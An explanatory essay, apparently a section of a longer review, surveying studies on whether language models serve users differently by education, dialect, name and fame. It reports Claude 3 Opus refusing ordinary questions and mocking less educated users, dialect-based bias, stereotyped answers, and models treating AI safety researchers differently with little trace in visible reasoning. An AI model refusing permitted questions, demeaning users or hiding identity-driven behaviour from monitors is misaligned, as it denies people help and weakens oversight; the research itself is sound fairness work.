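Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions that came without a user biography. For the same users, Llama refused 1.83% and GPT-4 refused 0.03%. Little schooling wasn't enough to cause Claude's higher refusal rate, because it refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans, slightly below its rate without a biography.

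Many of the exam questions Claude refused were on topics where a developer might want caution, such as weapons, drugs and nuclear power, but it answered the same questions for other users. It also withheld answers about anatomy and women's health. Asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with the user's interest in fishing, cars and folk music, and suggested asking a doctor.

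### The insult, with or without a wrong answer

In the ovulation reply, Claude also fails to treat the user as an equal, because it decides on an adult's behalf what they have reason to know. In another refusal, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Missing one exam answer hardly matters, but this reason for withholding it would be objectionable even if the answer were useless.

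Claude was sometimes insulting even when its answer was right. For example, it used imitation broken English to tell Alexei that a diagram with rectangles of different heights is a bar graph. If equal treatment only meant giving everyone equally good answers, Alexei would have no complaint.

It's hard to say how common this was. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report condescending, patronising or mocking language in Claude's responses to less educated users "43.74% of the time", compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. The percentage seems to be a share of refusals, since the paper introduces it while discussing refusals and MIT News describes it that way. If so, and if the rate was the same for less educated foreign users, about one in twenty of Claude's replies to them was a condescending refusal. However, an appendix to the 2024 version of the paper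 lists the bar graph reply, which isn't a refusal, among its examples of condescension. It's therefore unclear which replies the percentage is a share of, and it doesn't show that Claude mocked less educated users in nearly half of its replies.

Some of the mockery may also come from Claude mistaking the user's biography for a role to play, since people often begin a prompt by giving a model a character. In one reply, Claude wrote that its own schooling had stuck to practical things and that it knew more about car repair and whittling, which roughly matches Jimmy's biography. Another reply opens with a stage direction about speaking broken English and then describes life in "my village". If Claude was playing a role, some of its wrong answers could be attempts to answer as Jimmy would.

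Akpinar, Lee and colleagues found the same confusion in later tests (*Who's Asking?*, 2025), but it was rare. They examined 2,000 cases in which adding a description of the user changed whether the answer was correct. The model took on the user's identity in 35 of them, and in 868 it claimed not to know something it had answered without the description.

Role-play would partly excuse Claude's answers, because they would not reflect a judgement about what Jimmy deserved to know. But portraying a man with little schooling as a fool is still demeaning. Kong counts this kind of portrayal as a representational harm, and a real Jimmy would reasonably take it as mockery.

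Some evidence suggests that real people notice when an AI talks down to them. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) studied chatbots that try to correct financial misconceptions. Participants who got arguments below their level of sophistication felt less encouraged, and rated the AI as less competent and less useful, than those who got arguments at their own level. Arguments above participants' level had almost none of these effects.

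### Does this still happen on newer models?

The companies have long since replaced the three models that the MIT team tested. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the leading commercial models of 2025 or 2026 using the same biographies and questions. *Safer for Whom?* (November 2026) uses the MIT design to test three newer open models, but its biographies vary body size, race, gender and vulnerability to eating disorders rather than education.

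Akpinar and colleagues came closest to a replication when they described users at different reading levels to three Claude models. Two of their five sets of factual questions called for free-form answers, so their results don't depend on multiple choice. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet got 31.0% right for the lowest reading level and 40.8% for the highest. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 51.1% and 52.2%, but it still had a gap of five points on very hard science questions. Claude 3 Sonnet also lectured users it treated as gullible, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly didn't do.

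These results suggest improvement, but the comparison with the MIT study isn't exact. In their published example, the user with a low reading level is "a young student", who could easily be a child. They also told the models to act as objective question-answerers, which reduced the effects. Users with less authority didn't always get worse answers. On two sets of general-knowledge questions, a school pupil tended to get more accurate answers than an expert.

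Irrelevant personal details also made answers worse. When a professional swimmer from Colombia asked who invented the hovercraft, one model declined to answer because the question didn't seem related to swimming. The mentions of fishing and old cars may have affected the answers Jimmy and Alexei got in the same way. But hobbies can't explain the gap for Claude 3 Opus in the paired biographies, because the paired biographies listed identical hobbies.

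Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, avoided caricature by stating the user's identity in a few plain words, such as a high school, college or PhD education. They tested three open models from 2024 and 2025. On TruthfulQA, accuracy for one of them, Llama 3.3-70B, varied by up to 3.8% across 18 identities. Across the three models, factual accuracy varied more with education than with religion, race, career, age or gender. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on whittling and dropped g's, but it is fairly small without them. (Jimmy's biography also mixes little schooling with dialect, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares those two kinds of cue.)

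Social class produces a similar but less regular pattern. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, gave 15 models a stored profile of either a wealthy, well-connected user or one facing economic and social barriers. The models then took a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how Kevin probably feels when he unexpectedly gets a promotion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with the advantaged user and 77.4% with the disadvantaged one. Adding either profile therefore lowered its score by more than 10 points, while the gap between the two profiles was only 2.7 points, less than one question on the 33-question test. DeepSeek-R1 had a larger class gap, scoring 81.6% with the advantaged user and 76.6% with the disadvantaged one. Six models did significantly better for the advantaged user, but one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, did almost seven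 points better for the disadvantaged user.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of explanations instead of their accuracy. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, to explain maths and science problems to students with different incomes, schools, castes and races. Explanations for the most privileged and most marginalised students differed by up to 2.55 school grades in reading difficulty, and income made a significant difference in every model. A simpler explanation may well be better, and the prompts invited the models to tailor their replies. But the models also simplified for low-income students at India's elite engineering institutes, where income is hard to defend as a guide to ability because the students had already shown that they could do the work.

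In the broadest recent test, *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. The choice of facts varied with the person. The test can't show whether less educated people got worse facts, because it measured whether the facts stayed the same, not whether they were true, and each person's description combined education with many other traits.

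### Real users

All these studies used invented people. One reason, according to *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026), is that the large public collections of chats don't record who the users were, and gathering that information raises problems of consent and privacy.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) comes closer by giving models high-stakes questions after real users' conversation histories. There were often statistically significant differences between the answers given to different social groups, but they were limited in size. The models were also poor at inferring users' social groups, which users very rarely stated outright. An ordinary chat therefore gives a much weaker signal than Jimmy's biography. The result is less reassuring for someone whose assistant has stored the fact that they left school at sixteen. The researchers chose the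 questions, so the test doesn't show what happens when people ask their own.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) used questions that real people wrote. In its simulations, following the advice led to more wealth when the prompts came from respondents who knew more about finance. The prompts differed as well as the people, so this isn't evidence that the model gave anyone worse answers because of their perceived status. A counterfactual test would miss this gap because it keeps the question fixed. People with little schooling may lose more from not knowing what to ask than from getting worse answers to the same questions because of their education.

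## Does a user's dialect change the answer?

A user's dialect can change the answer, though not always for the worse. A dialect is a variety of a language, with its own grammar and vocabulary, used in a region or by a social group. It is a less explicit cue than the biographies in the MIT tests, which stated that a user had little schooling.

More than 30 million people speak African American English, which many papers call African American Vernacular English. It has its own rules, though outsiders often take it for Standard English with mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the example "he be walking to school". The unchanged "be" marks a habit, so the sentence means he usually walks to school, whether or not he is on his way there now. Standard English needs an extra word such as "usually"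 to make this clear. Speakers can also leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun".

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, has rules too. Speakers often drop the subject "I" and can end a clause with "lah" to soften it and signal solidarity. The word "one" can add emphasis, as in "Why you so Singlish one?", the title of a linguistics article.

### When a model judges the writer

Much of the best-known research on dialect is about models judging a text for somebody else, so it doesn't directly show how well a model serves the people who type to it. For example, a landlord might show an assistant a message written in African American English and ask whether the sender would make a good tenant. The landlord is the user, and the applicant may never learn that a model read the message.

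In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American and Standard English and asked what the writers were like. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the Standard English version had "am" instead of "be". When the researchers named African Americans as a group, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked them only with positive words, such as "brilliant". When only the dialect hinted at race, the same two models produced only negative words, such as "lazy". In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard English.

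Those models are now old, but the pattern persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative adjectives more likely than Standard American English did. Standard Nigerian English made them less likely, which suggests that models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as its speakers' race. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those of changing trivial details such as a liking for red or blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, which seems to reflect difficulty processing unfamiliar text more than a stereotype.

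Language models seem to show more dialect bias when they compare dialects side by side. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with an African American English original and a Standard English version with the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the Standard English version more favorably on nearly every trait, mostly by a small or moderate margin. When they saw both tweets together, the gaps generally grew. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes rose by 52% on average, although the increase was weaker in some other Llama models the team checked.

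Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the side-by-side gaps further for two of the three. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that models respond more favorably when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a tweet that the model could still read. A model may have learned to speak well of African Americans without learning to score a tweet in African American English fairly.

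The team also tried to train the bias out of Llama-3.1-8B by teaching it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the Standard English one. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated each tweet separately, but in side-by-side comparisons it narrowed four gaps and widened eight.

A recruiter who asks an assistant to rank two covering letters sets up this side-by-side comparison, though someone chatting alone usually doesn't. But users also submit their own writing when they ask an assistant to mark their essay or say whether their email sounds rude. If the model rates African American English as less polite or less intelligent, the user gets that rating as the answer.

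### Changed labels and "silent correction"

The audit *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested how models label and continue text. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English and had Google's Gemini translate each one into Standard English and then back. Six open-weight models labelled the sentiment of each version as positive, negative or neutral.

A label might change because the translation altered the tweet's tone, so the researchers also looked at a smaller set of "translation-stable" tweets. For these, the model gave the original and the back-translation the same label, and native speakers had judged the back-translation natural. The label still changed between African American and Standard English for 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model.

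The top of that range probably overstates the effect of dialect. The two models with the highest figures, Llama-3.1-70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, also often changed their label between two African American English versions of the same post, so their labels may be inconsistent regardless of dialect. The four steadier models changed 13% to 21% of their labels, which is still a lot for two versions of the same message. These figures count changes in either direction, so they don't show that the models labelled African American English more negatively.

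The "correction" in the title refers to a preference the researchers measured; they didn't observe models rewriting users' messages. They showed each model the start of a tweet and two ways to finish it. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole set, Standard English continuations were more predictable to all six models, even after an opening in African American English. This may be partly because Gemini wrote the Standard English versions, and machine-written text tends to be easy for models to predict. When asked outright to choose, most models still picked Standard English, but Gemma-3 picked African American English 63% of the time.

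When users ask an assistant to finish or edit their writing, this preference could replace their voice with a more standard one. It doesn't seem to come from failing to notice the dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues tested models on extracts from real interviews with speakers of African American English. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash was very good at spotting five grammatical features of the dialect. But when it wrote the next turn of the conversation, it used any of them only 5% of the time, compared with 14% for the human speakers. Whether an assistant should reply in a user's dialect is a separate question. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) examines each stage of a model's development for the sources of such biases.

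The audit also tested whether activation steering could reduce the preference without retraining the models. It ran each model on 7,000 pairs of tweets and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The average difference in activations between the two dialects gave a direction from Standard towards African American English. The audit then identified the four layers with the most influence on the model's preference, and added a little of that direction to those layers while the model was running.

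Steering made the models choose African American English continuations 18 to 24 percentage points more often after an African American English opening. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the share rose from 39% to 58%. On translation-stable posts, the African American English and Standard English versions got the same label 4 to 10 points more often, but between 13% and 36% of labels still changed with the dialect. Steering did little harm to the models' Standard English writing, except in Phi-3, where it became noticeably less fluent by the team's measure.

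Three native speakers on the research team also compared continuations without knowing which ones came from a steered model. They found the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in about 10%, and they called the steered text exaggerated much less often. But the rate at which a model picks a dialect isn't very stable. Before any steering, Gemma-3 picked African American English 43% of the time on the steering test set, compared with 63% in the main audit. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so people who use a commercial assistant can't apply it.

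### When the writer is the user

Counterfactual tests can show more directly whether dialect speakers get worse help. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) used 1,216 pairs of prompts covering four kinds of reasoning. For each pair, speakers of African American English rewrote a Standard English problem by hand. The leading models of the time did worse on the rewritten versions.

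It matters that people rewrote the problems by hand, because many studies use software to insert dialect features into Standard English sentences. According to De Timmerman and colleagues, features inserted by software lowered performance on reasoning problems considerably less than human rewrites did. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) instead used a language model to convert the questions, and speakers of the dialect rated the converted text as highly natural.

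A user's dialect can affect how respectfully a model treats them, as well as how accurately it answers. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages that native speakers had written in ten varieties of English. Native speakers rated the replies to less prestigious varieties, including Nigerian English, as more stereotyping and more condescending than replies to standard ones. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's but more stereotyping. The models are old, but this evidence is the closest to the relational complaint because it concerns how a model addressed the person writing to it.

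Non-native English raises a related problem. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that 34 open-weight models gave worse answers to less fluent requests for help with writing. The models mirrored users' weaker vocabulary and organisation, though not their spelling mistakes. This finding doesn't transfer directly to dialect, because a learner who writes "he walk" may have meant "he walks" and might welcome the correction, while a speaker of African American English may have written exactly what they intended.

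### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Irti Haq and Belén Saldías of the University of Washington tested whether models react to a user's identity itself or to how it is conveyed. They asked Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B for a short response to each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of".

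The study used six user profiles. In three, the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or White man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish or Standard English. The two models, Gemma and Qwen, produced over 24,000 responses in all. Qwen never refused, so the table shows only how often Gemma refused.

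| Group | User states identity | User gives no biography |
|---|---|---|
| Black / African American English | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Singaporean / Singlish | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| White / Standard English | 20.7% | 4.5% |

Stating an identity led to many more refusals than writing in a dialect. The cleanest comparison is between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White, because their requests differed by only one word. In the paper's statistical model, "Black" raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

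The bottom row of the table suggests that most of the apparent advantage of dialect came from leaving out the biography. Haq and Saldías conclude instead that dialect gets past safety filters that react to explicit identity words. But users who wrote in Standard English and gave no biography also got few refusals, slightly fewer than those who wrote in African American English. Only users who wrote in Singlish got clearly fewer refusals than those who wrote in Standard English.

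About 98% of the refusals also weren't explicitly about safety. Gemma asked for clarification or the rest of the prompt, which is fair when the prompt is half a sentence. The paper reasonably counts these replies as refusals because the user still has no answer and must ask again. An innocent misunderstanding wouldn't explain why the Black user had to ask again more often than the White user.

The researchers measured the quality of the answers by comparing them with the original Wikipedia text using BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Typical scores were about 0.88 out of 1. Saying "Black" or "Singaporean" instead of "White" lowered the score by 0.008 and 0.010, respectively. Among users without a biography, African American English scored 0.003 below Standard English and Singlish scored 0.007 above it. These differences are tiny, but a high similarity score doesn't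 guarantee that an answer is accurate. When the prompt was about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models gave dates from 2010 to 2013 for the end of his time in Congress.

The last measure was negative content. An automatic classifier estimated how likely each answer was to portray its subject negatively, and the researchers subtracted the Wikipedia text's score. When users stated their identity, answers to the Black and Singaporean users were slightly less negative than answers to the White user, by 0.005 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. When users wrote in dialect, answers were slightly more negative than those for Standard English, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish.

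Haq and Saldías take this to mean that dialect speakers get less filtered content, but their example is shaky. They say the dialect prompts brought blunter answers about Jackson, including one that mentioned his corruption conviction. In their appendix, however, that answer is Qwen's response to the plain Standard English prompt, and Gemma's answer to the Singlish prompt doesn't mention any scandal.

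A more serious weakness is that a single rewritten instruction represents each dialect, and the Wikipedia text after it stayed in Standard English. The African American English instruction used a casual greeting, a contracted future tense and respelled words, but no habitual "be" or missing "is". It was also chattier than the Standard English instruction. The results might therefore reflect an informal tone or one odd choice of words as much as a dialect.

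The researchers checked the wording against linguistic guides, but native speakers didn't write it. They argue that free rewriting could have changed how hard the prompts were, and limit their claims to how models react to dialect cues. That's a fair defence of the design, but thousands of responses to one instruction can't show how a model would respond to the many ways people write African American English or Singlish.

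### Are dialect speakers served worse?

There is good evidence that speakers of African American English have had worse service on reasoning problems, and also evidence that older models were more condescending to people who wrote in less prestigious varieties. The case is much weaker for refusals, where African American English did about as well as Standard English. Singlish did slightly better on refusals and on similarity to the reference text. The claim that dialect speakers are served worse is therefore too broad unless it specifies which dialect and which part of the service.

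Because the results are mixed, the average effect across dialects, tasks and models could be near zero while particular groups still had good reason to complain. If someone in Singapore has to clarify fewer requests, that doesn't help someone else who gets a wrong answer to a maths problem.

Less filtered content is harder to call better or worse. Dialect users are better informed if they get the facts of a politician's conviction while Standard English users get a vague account, but they lose a protection other users have if the filter would have removed abuse. We can't tell which is happening from a difference of 0.016 on an automatic scale.

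The studies of how models judge writers have more consistent results, but a model can associate a dialect with laziness and still answer its speakers' questions correctly. None of these experiments tested questions about anything like warfarin in African American English, so they don't show whether a model would still give the warning about bleeding if the dialect changed. Many speakers can switch to Standard English when they think it will help. If they have to switch to get an equally good answer, they do extra work that other users don't, and they can't easily tell when it's necessary.

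## Does a user's name or fame change the answer?

A user's name changes answers very little in most tests, though the changes tend to follow gender stereotypes. Fame had a clearer effect in the one study that tested for it, but mainly for people who are well known within AI.

A name can suggest a user's demographic group or identify a specific person. "Ashley" suggests a gender, and perhaps an age and an ethnicity. "Demis Hassabis" identifies the head of Google DeepMind, and a model's training data probably includes a great deal about him.

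Social scientists used names to look for discrimination long before chatbots existed. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications. Applications with names like Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

### How OpenAI tested names

The largest test of whether users' names affect a chatbot's answers comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT is fair to its users. Most earlier work had examined whether models are fair to people they assess for somebody else, such as job applicants. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, for example because its memory feature had stored it.

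The team started with 1.1 million real English messages from paying ChatGPT users. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next. They sorted messages, with a model's help, into 66 common tasks across nine domains, including law, health, employment and travel. One of the tasks was advice on medication, so the test covered questions like the one about warfarin.

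They then replayed each message as if the user had a different stored name. They used 30 common American first names to study gender, and another 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White men and women to study race. They tested six OpenAI models: the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, the newer GPT-4o and its smaller version GPT-4o mini, and two from the o1 series.

GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and rated whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would have to go to the woman. The researchers left out which answer had gone to whom. When they had tried including it, GPT-4o rated almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

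Two answers can also match a stereotype by chance. One real user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of the pairs, the woman will get the education meaning and the man the engineering one, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. The team therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero here. If women got education half the time and men only 5% of the time, the net rate would be 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.05, or 45%.

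ChatGPT's mix of answers to the real message differed between Ashley and Anthony. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", which is a good reason to distrust any single example.

### Rare in each answer, common in total

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a public summary of the study, mentions biases of up to around 1% in some domains on older models. That figure is an average over the tasks in a domain, so it doesn't show the rate for the worst task.

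A rate of 0.1% can still produce many stereotyped answers. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant answers a billion messages a day and knows the user's name for 15% of them. At a net rate of 0.1%, it would give 150,000 stereotyped answers a day. A named user who sent ten messages a day would get one about every hundred days.

These answers also mostly follow the usual stereotypes. For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes, such as steering Steve towards nursing more than Nancy, were only about a tenth as common. On Anderson's view, these answers matter more than their low rate suggests because they add to an existing hierarchy.

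Post-training greatly reduced the problem. The team compared four of the models with earlier versions that had learned to follow instructions but hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards high-scoring answers. On tasks chosen because they showed bias, the finished models had stereotype rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower. Before this stage, GPT-4o mini responded to "What is 44:4" by telling Melissa about infants and a Bible verse, and Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Other safeguards added late in training may also have contributed.

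Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

### Were the answers equally good?

GPT-4o also scored the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the team found no statistically significant difference in the scores by gender or race. This is the study's most reassuring result, and it contrasts clearly with what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found when Claude 3 Opus was told that a user had little schooling.

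OpenAI says that ChatGPT gives equally good answers whatever a name suggests about gender or race, but the paper describes that comparison only for GPT-4o mini, on a random sample of chats. A gap limited to medical questions could easily disappear in the average across those chats. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, also graded the answers.

The judge did find slight differences in style. It compared pairs of answers and chose, for example, the one with simpler language, so a result of 50% would mean no difference. Answers to users with female names were simpler 52.1% of the time and more concise 51.3% of the time. In career advice, they had the friendlier tone 53.5% of the time. When users asked for a story, those with female names were a little more likely to get a female main character, which not everyone would welcome.

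A few of the differences were in content, with answers to users with male names slightly more likely to include extra context, specific examples and, in code, checks for errors. A programmer called Jessica could reasonably object to getting less of this, even if the reply was friendly. But the differences are tiny, and human raters agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's judgments of which answers were simpler. Eloundou and colleagues treat this part of the work as a proof of concept.

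### How far to trust the result

The team checked the judge by showing a varied group of people 50 pairs of answers to public chats. Their average ratings of gender stereotypes closely matched GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.67 for comparisons between Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. So the low rates of racial stereotypes may be partly due to GPT-4o missing some of them. Judges built on Meta's and Anthropic's models didn't agree with people substantially better overall.

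OpenAI can be criticised for evaluating its own models. It chose the tasks, supplied the judge and used private chats, so outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data. However, it published its method and the instructions needed to run similar tests, and it reported unflattering results.

A name is also only one sign of who a user is. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write differently and ask about different things, which a test that changes only the name can't detect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared several ways of conveying the same identity and found that explicit descriptions of the user caused most of the differences between groups. Models didn't seem to connect a name with their internal representation of such a description. If so, Ashley and Anthony may get similar answers because the model infers little from their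 names, rather than because it would treat a woman and a man alike. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the same general point in its title.

Models break text into units called tokens. A common name may be a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) found that whole and split names led to different results even within the same ethnic group and gender. A test that compares an Emily with a Lakisha might therefore be measuring how familiar the name is as well as what it suggests about race. This helps explain a gap in results, but Lakisha may be treated worse whichever explanation is right.

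### Name tests on newer models

OpenAI made the name test part of its standard evaluations. Its April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 gives results for over 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Score for harmful gender stereotypes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

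OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 on par with GPT-5.1, so these versions show no clear progress. The score of 0.0112 isn't comparable with the 2024 rate for ordinary chats, although as a percentage it would be about 1%, roughly ten times that rate. The new prompts are much harder, and OpenAI divides the raw score by ten to allow for that. The test covers only male and female names, and GPT-4o is still the judge. OpenAI ran the test again on GPT-5.6 later in 2026.

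Most independent research on recent models addresses slightly different questions. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models that run on a user's own computer choose between two first names to fill a gap in a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male, with gender having the largest effect. These preferences show that names carry associations for the models, but they don't show that a user called Jamal gets a worse answer.

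*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested two models and found that both gave career advice to every identity group without refusing anyone, but their warmth varied by group. In 2024, OpenAI similarly found that everyone who asked for career advice got help, but the tone varied slightly.

### When the model recognises the user

None of these tests could show what happens when a model knows exactly who somebody is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which the AI research group Transluce published in August 2026. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

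- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers as the well-known ones;
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors, musicians and athletes;
- invented members of the American public, who served as the baseline.

Each identity gave Anthropic's Claude the same four tasks. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the list, and then said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In another, it estimated its chances of solving very hard exam questions. In the other two, it graded an assistant's answers out of 10 and responded to requests that might look harmful but often aren't. The user's identity had no direct bearing on any of these tasks.

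Claude was less confident and graded more harshly with well-known AI figures. Its confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, its estimated chance of solving the hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and the grades it gave fell by 0.11 out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name had some effect by itself.

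Fame by itself seemed to have little effect on Claude's confidence. When the researchers repeated the dilemmas with Claude's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its confidence with actors and athletes stayed within a quarter of a point of the baseline, while the drop for AI figures largely remained.

Some names produced much larger shifts than the averages suggest. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own choices fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which it stopped to reason rose by 25 percentage points. Safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but took the top five places in a ranking of overall effects. The study's researchers stress that the results describe how models react to a name, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

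On average, Claude didn't refuse well-known AI figures less often than the public, but its treatment of them varied a lot in other ways. It gave one prominent person substantive help with the sensitive requests 8 percentage points more often than it gave the public. It gave the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known critic of the AI industry, such help 13 points less often and treated her with suspicion 14 points more often. It would be troubling if models served critics worse, but one critic isn't enough to show that. These measures are also noisy, and chance alone typically moves one person's suspicion figure by nearly 3 points.

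An automated check found that Claude's visible reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. The check used only summaries of the reasoning, so it may have missed some cases, but anyone who relied on those summaries to monitor Claude for favouritism would see almost no sign of it.

### Does it happen in other models?

The main experiment used two versions of Claude, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, partly because they had shown some of the largest effects in a pilot. To test other models, Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, using the dilemmas and the grading. Confidence was lower for Askell on 22 of the 24, and the drop was statistically significant on 16. No model had significantly higher confidence for Askell. Newer models weren't consistently better or worse, but most were less likely than older ones to mention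 the user in their reasoning.

They also ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The average shifts were similar, but the ranking of individuals changed. Askell fell to 45th place, the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky came first, and an invented person employed by a real safety organisation came second. That makes it hard to read the rankings as a measure of how much models respect anyone. The general pattern seems reliable, but the exact order probably depends heavily on quirks of each model's training.

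### Better service, or only more caution?

The two large studies measure different things, so their numbers can't be compared directly. OpenAI counted stereotypes in answers to real requests, while Zhong and colleagues mostly recorded what models predicted about themselves or how they graded set answers. In both studies the effect was small on average but concentrated, in story writing for OpenAI and in a few individuals for Zhong and colleagues. OpenAI's older study used only first names like Ashley and Anthony, so it couldn't detect what a model does when it recognises somebody.

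On the evidence so far, models become more cautious when they recognize a user, and nobody has shown that they give better answers. If models usually overrate themselves, lower confidence could give well-known researchers a more accurate account than everyone else gets. But the study didn't check the predictions against what the models actually did. In the pilot, identity made no detectable difference on several tasks, which tended to have clear right answers. That is some reason to expect famous and unknown users to get the same facts about warfarin.

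Extra reasoning is the most likely real advantage for prominent users. On the sensitive requests, Claude reasoned in 19% of trials with members of the public and 51% with Hassabis. Reasoning uses computing power and often improves answers to difficult questions, so doing more of it for prominent people looks like Anderson's hierarchy of standing, in which sellers work harder for some customers than for others. Nobody measured whether the extra reasoning gave Hassabis better answers.

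Special treatment for well-known users can also harm ordinary users. If a restaurant takes more care when it recognises a food critic, the critic's review will mislead other diners, even if the critic never asked for the extra care. The people these models react to most strongly are disproportionately those whose job is to find fault with them. If an assistant is more careful with them than with the public, they may overlook problems that affect everyone else.

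## Do models agree more with users who seem educated or important?

Claude lost a little confidence when it recognised a prominent AI researcher. Most users aren't famous, but many mention a job or a degree, and others write as if they had one. Several models give in more readily when a user claims to be an expert, even if the user is wrong, while other models hardly react to the claim. The effect is larger and more consistent when the expert is someone other than the user.

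Deference means giving a user's claim extra weight because of who the user seems to be. It is narrower than sycophancy, which also includes agreeing with all users regardless of who they seem to be.

### How to measure deference

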